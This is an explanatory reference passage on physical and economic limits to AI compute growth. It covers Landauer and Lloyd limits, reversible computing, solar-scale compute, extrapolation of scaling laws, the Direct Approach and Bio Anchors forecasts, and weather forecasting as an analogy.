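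Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can become. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free and electricity prices stayed the same, computation would cost one-eleventh as much. A 207-fold gain in efficiency would then reduce the cost to about 1/2,300 of its 2023 level, and improvements in manufacturing could not reduce it further (calculation for this reference).

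### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit does not apply to operations that can run backwards. A NOT gate erases nothing because its output determines its input. An AND gate erases information, but a Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It flips the third of its three inputs only if the other two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which pass through unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs.

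Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can consist entirely of reversible steps. The computer keeps its intermediate results until it has an answer, copies the answer to blank memory, and then runs backwards to clear those intermediate results. In principle, it recovers nearly all the energy it used, but it needs extra steps and memory.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a computer can take in information with almost no heat if it is supplied with memory already set to zero. A fair count includes the energy used to clear that memory. Correcting errors also releases heat. If one logical step in a million goes wrong, correction takes at least a millionth of kT ln 2 per step on average, so the machine's energy use per step could be at most six orders of magnitude below the Landauer figure (calculation for this reference).

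Existing reversible circuits are much further from these ideals. They save energy by charging and discharging their wires slowly, and *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing them, describes the trade of speed for energy as roughly one for one. When such a circuit erases a bit, it loses about as much energy as an ordinary switch, far more than kT ln 2. The paper therefore recommends the technique for repetitive work such as the arithmetic in AI chips. Some superconducting circuits have come closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder that lost 24 kT per junction, or 35 times kT ln 2 (calculation for this reference). Refrigerating such circuits takes additional energy.

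Reversible computing saves energy by running chips more slowly, so the same work requires more chips. Suppose an H100 could use a tenth of the energy per operation by running ten times as slowly. Doing the same work for five years would save $2,700 of electricity but require nine more chips at $30,000 each (calculation for this reference). Chips would have to become about a hundred times cheaper for the electricity savings to cover the extra chips, so this technology makes more sense if chips are plentiful and energy is scarce.

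### The limits of Bremermann and Lloyd

Landauer's limit concerns heat and sets no maximum speed. In 1962, Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no computer can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. He started from the total energy of the mass, mc². By the uncertainty principle, distinguishing two energy levels within a time t requires a gap of about h/t between them, where h is Planck's constant. This gives a maximum rate of mc²/h.

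Lloyd uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to move to a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting one. If each logical operation requires such a move, a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, four times Bremermann's ratio. For one kilogram, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among more gates doesn't change the total rate, because each gate then runs more slowly.

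No known machine comes close to this rate, because nearly all of a computer's energy is in the mass of its particles. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to convert that mass into radiation at over 500 million degrees and still control every step. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

Lloyd also estimates a limit for ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram could then perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so even if each counts as 10,000 elementary steps, the gap is 21 orders of magnitude. The ordinary-matter computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, one kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the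 power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth (calculations for this reference).

Lloyd's speed limit may not be a strict limit. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum system whose state is spread over many steps of a program at once. Neighbouring stages overlap, so the system passes through only about three fully distinguishable states however long the program is, and the number of steps per unit of energy grows without limit. The steps happen in the right order, though their timing is very uncertain. Jordan concludes that a real speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. A review, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), accepts this point. In Jordan's basic construction, speed also falls as the program gets longer, though less steeply than energy, so his result doesn't offer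 a way to build a fast computer.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same reasoning to all matter within the cosmic horizon and finds that this matter can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Such limits are so high that energy and heat will become obstacles to AI development long before the speed at which matter can compute does.

### The Forethought count

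In what they call a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson and colleagues ask how far effective compute could grow if physics were the only limit, setting aside regulation and other human constraints. Better chips could add about 6 orders of magnitude, which is the Landauer figure rounded down.

More energy could add another 5 orders of magnitude on Earth. AI chips used an estimated 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Collecting all of the Sun's output from space would add 9 more orders. In total, physical compute could grow by 11 orders of magnitude on Earth and 20 in the solar system.

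Their largest item is better software, at about 13 orders of magnitude. They start from an estimate that a person's brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. They assume that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which is 5 orders more. They add another 4 to 12 orders because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13.

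None of these numbers come from physics. Landauer's limit follows from thermodynamics and applies to any machine that erases bits, but no known law gives the minimum number of operations needed to learn mathematics or medicine. The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but even its 10²⁴ FLOP is an estimate. Better software makes each operation more useful without increasing the number of operations, so the 33 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues get by adding everything up include gains in efficiency as well as in the amount of computation.

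The software estimate is also easy to change. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives 13 orders of magnitude in its summary but 12 in its main text. Using 12 lowers the total to 32. GPT-6 Astra reportedly took just under 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁹. Using that figure in the original calculation reduces the gap with the brain from 5 orders to 3 and the central estimate from 13 to 11.

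Taken literally, a gain of 13 orders of magnitude would let a developer match a 10²⁹ FLOP run with 10¹⁶ FLOP, about ten seconds of work for one H100. At today's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would have only 9 million parameters (calculations for this reference). It is hard to see how a model that small could store a frontier model's knowledge. A different method might use more parameters, and the gain might exist only for very large runs. Given these possibilities, 13 is better treated as a guess about future algorithms, much less certain than the figures for energy.

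### A year of sunlight

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, that is enough for about 4 × 10⁵³ FLOP, about 27 orders of magnitude above the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training run. The table gives the same calculation for smaller power supplies and less efficient chips. Each entry is the number of orders of magnitude above Grok 4's run if a single run used all the power for one year, with the chips always at full speed. The calculations, made for this reference, assume world electricity use of 3 × 10¹² watts.

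| Power supply | Today's chips (10¹³ FLOP/J) | Best CMOS (1.2 × 10¹⁵) | Ten erasures (3 × 10¹⁹) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One gigawatt | 2.8 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| World electricity | 6.3 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 3,000 times world electricity | 9.8 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| The Sun | 20.4 | 22.5 | 26.9 |

The 27 orders in the corner and Forethought's 20 describe the same physical resources. About 3.6 of the 7 orders between them come from the starting point. Davidson and colleagues start from all the world's AI chips, which at 0.2 per cent of world electricity would use 6 gigawatts and perform 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year, nearly 4,000 times Grok 4's training run. They lose another order by rounding 6.5 down to 6 and 5.5 down to 5. The last 2.3 come from the energy shares. Multiplying 6 gigawatts by 100, 3,000 and a billion gives 1.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about a two-hundredth of the Sun's output, partly because AI never gets more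 than 30 per cent of the supply (calculations for this reference).

Computers that used the whole output of the Sun would need a sphere with a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to radiate the heat at 300 kelvin. Colder computers would use less energy to erase bits in space, where they can radiate heat without a refrigerator, but at 30 kelvin each square metre radiates only a ten-thousandth as much, so the sphere would have to be 100 times as wide. The silicon is less of a problem. At 700 watts per H100, the chips needed to use all of this power would weigh about 8 × 10²⁰ kilograms without packaging or cooling, roughly 1 per cent of the mass of the Moon (calculations for this reference).

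### The nearer limits

A developer would reach several other limits long before running out of sunlight. The next table ranks them by the power a single run could use and converts that power to compute at an H100's efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. As before, the calculations, made for this reference, assume that the run lasts a year and the chips are never idle.

| Limit | Power (watts) | Orders above a one-gigawatt site | Orders above Grok 4's run |
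|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI chips in Forethought's count | 3 to 9 × 10⁹ | 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| World electricity | 3 × 10¹² | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Delay, for training steps of one second | 10²⁰ | 11 | 12.9 |

Chip production is the nearest limit, less than 3 orders of magnitude away. It restricts how fast compute can grow, and factories can raise it every year. The figure in the table is out of date, since Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. That many H100s would use about a gigawatt, and it would take over 4 billion to use all of the world's electricity.

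The next limit is electricity. A single training run would have to compete with homes and industry long before it could use the world's entire supply, so a tenth of that supply is a more realistic limit, one order of magnitude lower. Beyond that, developers would have to pay for new power stations.

Waste heat becomes a planetary problem at about 2.6 orders of magnitude above present electricity use. If nuclear or fusion plants added 1 per cent to the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight, the planet would warm by about 0.6 degrees before feedbacks (calculation for this reference). Solar power on the ground adds less heat because most of that sunlight would have warmed the surface anyway, so Forethought's 3,000-fold expansion of solar power could exceed the heat limit in the table.

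Communication delay is the most distant of the four limits, but how distant depends on the task. During training, chips regularly have to combine their results before they can continue. In a one-second step, light can cross 300,000 kilometres. A disc of solar panels that wide, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would intercept 10²⁰ watts. Tasks that need faster exchanges would reach the limit at a much smaller size. On the sphere around the Sun, a signal would take up to 29 minutes to cross, so a run that waited for one crossing per step could complete only about 18,000 steps a year (calculations for this reference). The 4 × 10⁵³ operations a year that the Sun could power would therefore be easier to use in millions of separate runs than in a single one.

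## What the remaining orders of magnitude would buy

Davidson and colleagues estimate that compute could grow by about 6 more orders of magnitude from better chips, 11 if AI also uses the energy available on Earth, and 20 with all of the Sun's output. A single training run that used the Sun's whole output for a year could use 27 orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4's. The table applies four relations that researchers have fitted to real models to each of these increases and, for comparison, to a single order of magnitude. The calculations assume that the compute used in one training run grows by each amount and that methods stay the same.

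The first loss column uses OpenAI's exponent of 0.05 with no floor, and the second uses DeepMind's original exponent of 0.155 with a floor of 1.7 nats. Both start from Grok 4's training compute. Capability rises by 0.39 item-response units per order of magnitude of compute, and the time horizon grows as C^0.62. The columns for capability and time horizon start from GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at 214 minutes in January 2026. A year means a year of round-the-clock work (calculations for this reference).

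| Further orders | Loss, no floor (nats) | Loss, floor 1.7 (nats) | Capability gained (units) | In GPT-4 to GPT-5 gaps | Time horizon |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.778 | 0 | 0 | 214 minutes |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.754 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.709 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 years |
| 11 | 0.34 | 1.702 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2,700 years |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.700 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 1 billion years |
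| 27 | 0.05 | 1.700 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 22 trillion years |

### Reading the 20-order row

Twenty more orders of magnitude of compute would cut the loss by 90 per cent on the fit without a floor and by 4 per cent on the fit with one. Without a floor, the typical probability a model gives the right token would rise from 30 to 89 per cent. Ordinary text is probably not that predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their curve to flatten near 1.7 nats. With a floor, the first six orders would remove 88 per cent of the reducible loss, leaving 0.009 nats for the other fourteen.

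Both columns also assume that there is enough training text. In Kaplan and colleagues' recipe, training data grow as the 0.27th power of compute, so 20 more orders of magnitude of compute would require 250,000 times as much text. In DeepMind's recipe, data grow roughly as the square root of compute, so the same increase would require ten billion times as much. The corrected fit gives 36 trillion tokens as optimal at Grok 4's scale, and ten billion times that is 3.6 × 10²³ tokens. Eight billion people who each produced 20,000 tokens a day would need about six million years to supply them (calculations for this reference).

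Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, assume more realistically that compute is plentiful and text is not. They found that the existing ways of using extra compute on a fixed amount of text, training larger models and making more passes over the data, eventually lead to overfitting. They fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to 30 times its usual strength. Loss then fell as a power law in the number of parameters, so they could judge the method by the loss its curve approaches as models grow instead of by its result at one compute budget. For a developer with 20 more orders of magnitude of compute and hardly any more text, that limit would matter far more than the exponent.

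The capability column is harder to picture. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and place OpenAI's o1-mini half a jump above GPT-4. But they have no clear answer to what a system two jumps beyond the best current model could do, and the system in this row is 7.4 jumps ahead. Existing benchmarks would be little help because such a system would score close to the maximum. On a test with a slope of 1 where GPT-5 scores 50 per cent, a gain of 7.8 units would raise the score to 99.96 per cent (calculation for this reference).

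The time horizon stops being a meaningful measure long before it reaches a billion years, so that figure is not a forecast. On this curve, the horizon passes forty years, the length of a career, after seven further orders of magnitude (calculation for this reference), and beyond that point nobody could do the tasks that are supposed to define it. The billion-year figure also adds no information to the capability column, since it comes from putting the same gain into Ho and colleagues' conversion formula.

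### How little of this distance the data cover

Kaplan and colleagues' compute law is based on data spanning eight orders of magnitude. The smallest and largest combinations of parameters and tokens in DeepMind's experiments differ by at most 4.4 orders (calculation for this reference). Whitfill and colleagues checked the horizon law over about four orders, and the item-response slope comes from a dozen Llama models. The widest of these ranges is less than half of 20 orders.

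Twenty orders of magnitude is also the gap between GPT-5's training compute, around 10²⁶ FLOP, and one million FLOP, which is too little to train a model with 1,000 parameters on 200 tokens. The horizon law would give such a model a horizon of five billionths of a second (calculations for this reference). The billion-year horizon comes from the same formula and is no more credible.

### Errors in the slope and in the limit

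The return to compute, k, ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the Llama families. Over 20 orders of magnitude of compute, that gives a gain of 5.5 to 9.2 units, or 5.3 to 8.8 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The corresponding horizons range from 290,000 to 230 billion years (calculations for this reference). Much shorter extrapolations are also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' horizon forecast for October 2028, made three years ahead, has a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

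The location of the physical limit is uncertain by several orders as well. Less favourable assumptions about erasures and reliable storage bring the limit for chips about three orders closer, and reversible computing could move it the other way. What an error of three orders does to the result depends on the curve (calculations for this reference):

| Relation | 17 orders | 20 orders | 23 orders |
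|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability gained (units) | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Loss above the floor (nats) | 0.00018 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| Time horizon (years) | 14 million | 1 billion | 74 billion |

Under logarithmic returns, the error moves the ceiling by about 1.2 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Under saturation, it changes almost nothing, because the curve reaches its floor long before then. Under the horizon law, it changes the predicted horizon by a factor of about 70.

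The slope matters more than the limit in the capability column. Across the range of k, capability at this distance varies by 3.7 units, as much as it would if the limit moved by nine and a half orders of magnitude (calculation for this reference). Training another family of models at many sizes would therefore improve the estimate of the ceiling more than working out more exactly how many bits a multiplication erases.

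### How long the journey takes

How long it would take to gain these orders of magnitude depends on how fast compute grows. The next table gives the years needed if compute keeps growing fivefold a year, if it grows 1.49-fold a year through better chips alone, and if it grows linearly, adding 0.8 times today's level each year (calculations for this reference).

| Further orders | Fivefold a year | 1.49-fold a year | Fixed yearly addition |
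|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 11 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 35 | 1.25 million |
| 11 | 16 | 64 | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 29 | 115 | 1.25 × 10²⁰ |
| 27 | 39 | 156 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |

Increasing compute by twenty orders of magnitude would take about 29 years at the recent growth rate and some 10²⁰ years on the linear path, about nine billion times the age of the universe. The 29-year figure is only arithmetic, since it would require surrounding the Sun with solar panels and chips by the mid-2050s, and nothing in the record of data-centre construction suggests that this is possible. But the gap between the two figures shows that the type of growth matters far more than the location of the limit. Moving the limit by three orders of magnitude changes the 29 years by only about four. On the linear path, a century of additions would raise capability by only 0.7 units, less than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5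 (calculations for this reference).

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed one way to interpret a very low loss in practical terms, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from an expert's. If the judge can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, they reason, the model must be about as competent at writing such papers as the experts are.

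Barnett and Besiroglu start with an ideal judge, like the one in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of two models. This judge needs an average of about 1.76/L tokens to become 90 per cent confident that a model wrote the text, where L is the reducible loss. People are worse at this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a "slowdown" factor. They then choose a length of text and use DeepMind's curve to find the compute at which the judge would need that much text.

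For a paper of 5,600 tokens (Epoch AI's estimate of the average length) and a slowdown of 53 (the median that Epoch AI uses), the reducible loss must fall to 0.017 nats. That takes 10³¹ FLOP on DeepMind's original curve, 4.3 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training compute. On the corrected curve, it takes about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (calculations for this reference).

By this method, the length of text over which a model passes as human keeps growing as a power of compute, even as the loss column flattens near its floor. At Grok 4's scale, a typical judge would need about 1,200 tokens to tell the model's text from a human's. After 20 more orders of magnitude of compute, the judge would need about 1.5 million, the length of a shelf of novels (calculation for this reference).

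Barnett and Besiroglu regard the result as an upper bound, because a system may be highly competent without resembling a person, as when a Go program beats everyone but is still easy to tell from a human player. They also assume that DeepMind's law, which comes from internet text, holds for scientific writing and over many more orders of magnitude. A commenter on Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* (transformative AI, with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution) suggests that developers may already have used most of the scientific papers they can get. If so, more text of other kinds could keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science.

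Nobody has measured the two weakest inputs, the length of text and the slowdown, and Epoch AI took its ranges for them from an internal poll. Since compute rises as the 6.5th power of the required accuracy, doubling the length multiplies the compute needed by 88, and doubling the slowdown divides it by 88. Varying the slowdown between its 15th and 85th percentiles, about 10 and 290, changes the compute needed by 9.5 orders of magnitude. Varying the length across its 80 per cent interval, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, changes it by 13 orders (calculations for this reference). Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* tried several other settings, none of which it considered wildly implausible, and some of them delayed the median forecast by decades.

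Epoch AI's model, run with its own settings and assuming continued growth in spending, chips and algorithms, gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050. Epoch AI did not present these figures as its overall view. Barnett's central estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which is 3 to 8 orders of magnitude above Grok 4, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable upper bound. He also thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

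Forecasters don't necessarily agree with the result a model produces from their own estimates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs estimates from a forecasting tournament through the Direct Approach model. The superforecasters' inputs gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the experts' gave 65 per cent. When asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75 per cent and the experts said 16 per cent. Either they doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI, or they had not worked out what their own growth estimates implied.

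### Twelve orders at once

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; an OOM is an order of magnitude), Daniel Kokotajlo asked what researchers could have built with the ideas of 2020 if their computers had suddenly become a trillion times more powerful. His answers, which he reached without fitted curves, included an agent trained on an enormous collection of video games, a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 whose copies work together like the staff of an organisation, and a simulation of evolution. He thought it very likely that at least one such project would transform the world.

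Twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 is 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, nearly nine orders above Grok 4, so the scenario falls between the 6-order and 11-order rows. The scenario is useful because a sceptic has to say what each project would lack, and can't just point to a flattening loss. Some of the projects don't depend on human text, so neither the floor nor the shortage of data applies to them. But a list of projects is no evidence that any would work, because it is easy to imagine a design and overlook whatever would stop it.

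Simulated evolution is a good example. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with biology, included a figure for all the calculations animal brains have ever done. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives that figure as 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Twenty more orders of magnitude would bring a run of Grok 4's size to 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, enough to repeat those calculations 50 times (calculation for this reference). This leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could be much larger.

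Cotra's forecast also shows which errors matter over many orders of magnitude. Her central date was in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about twenty years too late. He finds that her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but that she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200 per cent. She based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition and warned that she had researched this input least. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer numbers into a later version of the model, its date moved to 2030.

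The forecasts had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure is 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 years at the second. At the faster rate, moving the target by three orders changes the time needed by only three years. At that rate, effective compute would have grown by about six orders between 2020 and 2026, half of Kokotajlo's twelve (calculations for this reference).

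## Do distant physical limits matter?

Physical limits matter only if nothing else stops progress first. Money might run out, or capability might level off however much compute is available. Progress might also slow without stopping, or AI systems might speed it up by taking over the research. Some of the disagreement between these expectations is about how to measure progress.

### Running out of money

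Each equal gain in capability has required multiplying compute by about the same factor, and cheaper chips have supplied only about a quarter of the growth in compute. Developers have therefore had to multiply their spending too, which they can't keep doing for long.

Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion. Three tenfold increases would bring the cost to $1 trillion, roughly 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, that takes five and a half years, and better chips add another order of magnitude of compute in the meantime (calculation for this reference). Compute would then be about four orders of magnitude higher, far short of the 11 that physics may allow on Earth.

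Physics still matters to this argument because it limits how far the price of computation can fall. With present chip technology, the price might fall to about 1/2,300 of its 2023 level at the lowest, and a fixed budget would then buy 3.4 orders of magnitude more computation (calculation for this reference).

However, developers depend on revenue, which may grow faster than scores. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West cites an OpenAI blog post showing the company's computing power and revenue each roughly tripling every year. He takes OpenAI to mean that the investment pays off because the value of the results rises exponentially, as costs do.

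Ord accepts the figures but not the claim that more compute caused the rise in revenue. If tripling compute caused revenue to triple, revenue would follow a power law in compute with an exponent very close to 1. He finds that implausible because revenue also depends on customers, competitors and prices. The exponent would also have had to stay at 1 while developers shifted from pre-training to reinforcement learning and inference. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, or that the company sets prices to make revenue keep up with investment. He doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

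Ord is probably right about the cause, but the investment can pay off with a smaller exponent. If compute triples while chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49, spending only doubles. Revenue then keeps pace with spending if it grows as compute to the power 0.64. Time horizons grow roughly as training compute to the power 0.62 when methods stay the same, so revenue proportional to the horizon would almost keep up, even without better algorithms (calculations for this reference).

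There is little evidence on AI's actual value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites revenue growth of about threefold a year at AI companies, but notes that outside investment pays for most of the spending. That counts against Ord's suggestion that revenue sets the amount of compute. The paper also cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and a study finding that chatbots are worth much more to users than companies earn from them.

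In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied five older uses of computing, which have a longer record: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. After adjusting for the growing difficulty of finding oil, they found that each tenfold increase in BP's computing power was associated with a 43-percentage-point rise in the success rate of its exploratory offshore wells. An average offshore well costs $650 million, so even a gain of a few percentage points can pay for a supercomputer.

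The figure of 43 points is hard to take literally. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at that rate would have added 228 points. The adjustment for difficulty subtracts 14 points a year, or 294 over the same period (calculations for this reference). A regression cannot reliably separate two opposing trends of that size. The data for three other oil companies were too sparse or too erratic to use. The example still shows that a company may pay for more computing despite a poor return per operation when each success is worth enough.

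The cost of the leading chess systems peaked when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and then fell. Chess programs still kept improving, because computing became cheaper and methods got better. Cost is therefore a good reason to expect compute to grow more slowly within a decade, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop then.

### Converging on a ceiling

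Money would matter less if more compute hardly improved models. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that models trained on small budgets will approach the performance of the best. They assume that models learn to predict a fixed kind of text, that loss follows DeepMind's curve, and that everyone benefits from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. The irreducible loss is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference:

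gap = A × C₀^−α × (3.92^−αt − 14^−αt).

Here t is time in years, C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start (about 10²⁰ FLOP), A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. The gap first widens, because the large developer's loss falls faster. It then narrows, because the large developer has little reducible loss left while the small one is still improving. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point:

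t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α ln 3.57) = 3.3 years.

The starting budget doesn't affect this date. With an exponent close to the one in OpenAI's 2020 law, the turning point comes after about ten years.

The table shows the two developers over twenty years. The last column uses the item-response slope from the Llama models, 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute (calculations for this reference).

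| Years | Large budget relative to small | Gap in loss (nats) | Small developer's reducible loss relative to large | Gap in capability (units) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 52 | 4.3 |

The two developers' figures converge only in the third column. The ratio of their reducible losses and the gap in their capability both keep growing, and after ten years the capability gap is twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The race would also reach the cost limit before the last row, where the large developer's training run costs about $110 trillion.

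Small users catch up faster if they only want to run a model. A user whose inference costs fall tenfold can run a model with ten times the parameters, which a developer would train with about a hundred times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the model size a user can afford grows ninefold a year, until the user can run the best model available.

Gundlach and colleagues' data support this part of the argument better than the part about training. On MMLU-Pro, the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens closed most of their gap with the best models at any price. But MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so some convergence was inevitable. For training budgets, they had to use parameter count as a proxy for compute. They call those results inconclusive, and the gap between small models and the best appeared constant or growing. The largest gap, in 2023 and 2024, also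 came earlier than their model predicted.

The paper allows for important exceptions. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, so the model is no longer approaching a fixed distribution of human text. A tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in a rare skill such as arithmetic. In a contest, a competitor with more compute can look for situations its rival handles badly. These exceptions now cover much of what leading developers do, since reinforcement learning has become a large part of training.

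Gundlach and colleagues note that players in a contest may see diminishing returns again as they approach perfect play. Ord adds in the discussion that reinforcement learning improves only abilities that developers can check automatically and care enough about to train. Where neither condition holds, human text may remain the main source of learning, and its ceiling would still apply.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, distant physical limits hardly matter. In their model, the gap in loss changes little even if investment stops growing after five years, because the large developer is already on the flat part of the curve.

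### A slow climb and the weather

A logarithmic curve never levels off. If each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding the same amount, slower growth in compute delays the next gain but doesn't prevent it. Physical limits would then end the gains eventually, but only after compute had grown a great deal more. The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the task leaves room for improvement until compute reaches those limits.

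Weather forecasting is a good test because the atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can predict. Thompson and colleagues used records from NOAA, the American weather agency, whose three-day temperature forecasts had an average error of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by about a third of a degree for both three-day and seven-day forecasts.

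Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how conditions in each box affect its neighbours. Smaller boxes give a more detailed forecast, but halving their length, width and height takes eight times the computation. Europe's main forecasting centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016.

Thompson and colleagues fitted the errors both as a logarithmic function of computing power and as a power law. The table uses their constants to show how much more computing power than NOAA's approximate 2017 level it would take to make each forecast as accurate as the forecast made one day less in advance (calculations for this reference).

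| Forecast | Error (°F) | Extra computing power, logarithmic fit | Extra computing power, power-law fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 days | 3.0 | | |
| 4 days | 3.4 | 15-fold | 50-fold |
| 5 days | 4.0 | 40-fold | 160-fold |
| 6 days | 4.5 | 28-fold | 28-fold |
| 7 days | 5.0 | 58-fold | 160-fold |

NOAA's computing power has grown by about 50 per cent a year, so on the logarithmic fit each extra day of forecast takes seven to ten years. Making a 14-day forecast as good as the 7-day forecast of 2017 would take 8 to 12 orders of magnitude more computing power, if each later day needs no larger a factor than the days in the table (calculations for this reference). That is about as much as Earth's energy and better chips could supply.

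We can't tell from the record which formula is right. Both explain over 90 per cent of the variation in three-day errors, but after nine more orders of magnitude of computing power, the logarithmic fit predicts a perfect forecast and the power law an error of 1.5 degrees (calculation for this reference). Both fits may also overstate the effect of computing power, because satellites and other observations improved over the same decades, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate. Thompson and colleagues answer that weather agencies establish the causal link by experiment, for example by letting the current computer run for twice as long to test the effect of one twice as fast.

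Chaos makes the later days of a forecast harder to predict, because small errors in the starting data grow until they spoil the forecast, and errors in the smallest features grow fastest. Suppose that making the starting data ten times as detailed adds four days to the useful forecast, and each further tenfold improvement adds half as many days as the one before. The total gain can never exceed eight days, whereas on a logarithmic curve every tenfold improvement would add four (illustrative calculation for this reference).

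Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit of weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) describes a dilemma for AI models. To be realistic, they must reproduce the chaos of the atmosphere, but if they do, they can't predict beyond a certain time from imperfect data. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the two-week figure. In that study, adjusting the starting conditions with a machine-learning model produced skilful forecasts at about twice the usual estimate of the limit. The result, which the paper calls an existence proof, shows that such starting conditions exist, but finding them before the weather happens is harder.

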